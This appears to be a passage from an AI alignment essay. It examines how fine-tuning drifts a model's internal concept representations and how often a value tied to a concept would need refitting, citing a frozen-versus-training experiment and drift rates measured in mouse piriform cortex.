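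In one version, these representations came from a frozen copy of the language model, and in the other from the model in training. Over 1,000 training steps, the variance of the small network's output was 0.002 with the frozen copy and 0.087 with the changing model, about 43 times as much. The final model also scored lower when the representations came from the changing model, with 87.1% instead of 90.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which another AI model compares answers.

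The comparison used one language model with eight billion parameters, and the small network learned to adjust rewards rather than estimate values. Chu designed the network's output to be close to a shaping reward that leaves the best behavior unchanged, so it would not give an agent a lasting desire. The experiment still shows that fine-tuning can change a model's representations enough to disturb a fixed readout.

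It also suggests a way to keep a concept fixed without stopping all learning. An agent could have two world models, one that keeps learning and a frozen copy used only to recognize the concept. The agent would describe each plan in text or images, and the frozen copy would assess the description, so the value would stay attached to the original representation. But the frozen copy could not interpret descriptions of technologies invented after its training, and the description might leave out whatever made a plan harmful. The concept could also stop being coherent in new situations, as Byrnes fears, even if its representation never changed.

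Chu measured the output of a whole network, not the direction of a single concept. To measure a direction, an engineer could average a model's activations over many texts about the moon, subtract the average for similar texts about other things, and repeat this on the same texts after fine-tuning. The cosine of the angle between the two directions would give the fraction of a locked value that remains, if the strength of the activity has not changed.

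The engineer would also need to measure noise, as Schoonover and colleagues did by comparing trials within a day. Suppose two different samples of texts give directions with a cosine of 0.95 in the original model, and comparing different samples before and after fine-tuning gives 0.76. If the noise is independent, the cosine due to training alone is 0.76 / 0.95 = 0.8, so a locked value of 10 would now be 8.

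### The price of refitting

An engineer would have to move a stale value to the concept's new direction more often if the drift is faster or if less loss is acceptable. The table assumes a steady turn in one direction, at the rates Schoonover and colleagues measured for odors the mice smelled daily (0.4° a day) and for odors they smelled every eight days (1.3° a day).

| Lowest acceptable value, starting from 10 | Turn at which the value reaches it | Days at 0.4° a day | Days at 1.3° a day |
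|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 8° | 20 | 6 |
| 9.5 | 18° | 45 | 14 |
| 9 | 26° | 65 | 20 |
| 5 | 60° | 150 | 46 |

The table is probably too optimistic even for the piriform cortex, because those rates understate the drift. It also covers only the moon's value. Other concepts may move into the old direction well before the moon has lost half its value, so the engineer would have to test those too.

Each refit needs new labels, or at least old examples whose labels are still correct. Photographs of the moon are easy to get, while "human flourishing" would require something like Byrnes's labeled videos. Between refits, the agent acts on a partly outdated value, and a capable agent could do a lot in 20 days.

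Checks on an artificial agent may also be better scheduled by the amount of training than by calendar time, because its representations change when training changes its parameters. An agent that trained overnight on a large body of new data might need a refit by morning, even though it would need none after a month without learning. It would be safer to run a check before the agent acts on what it has just learned.
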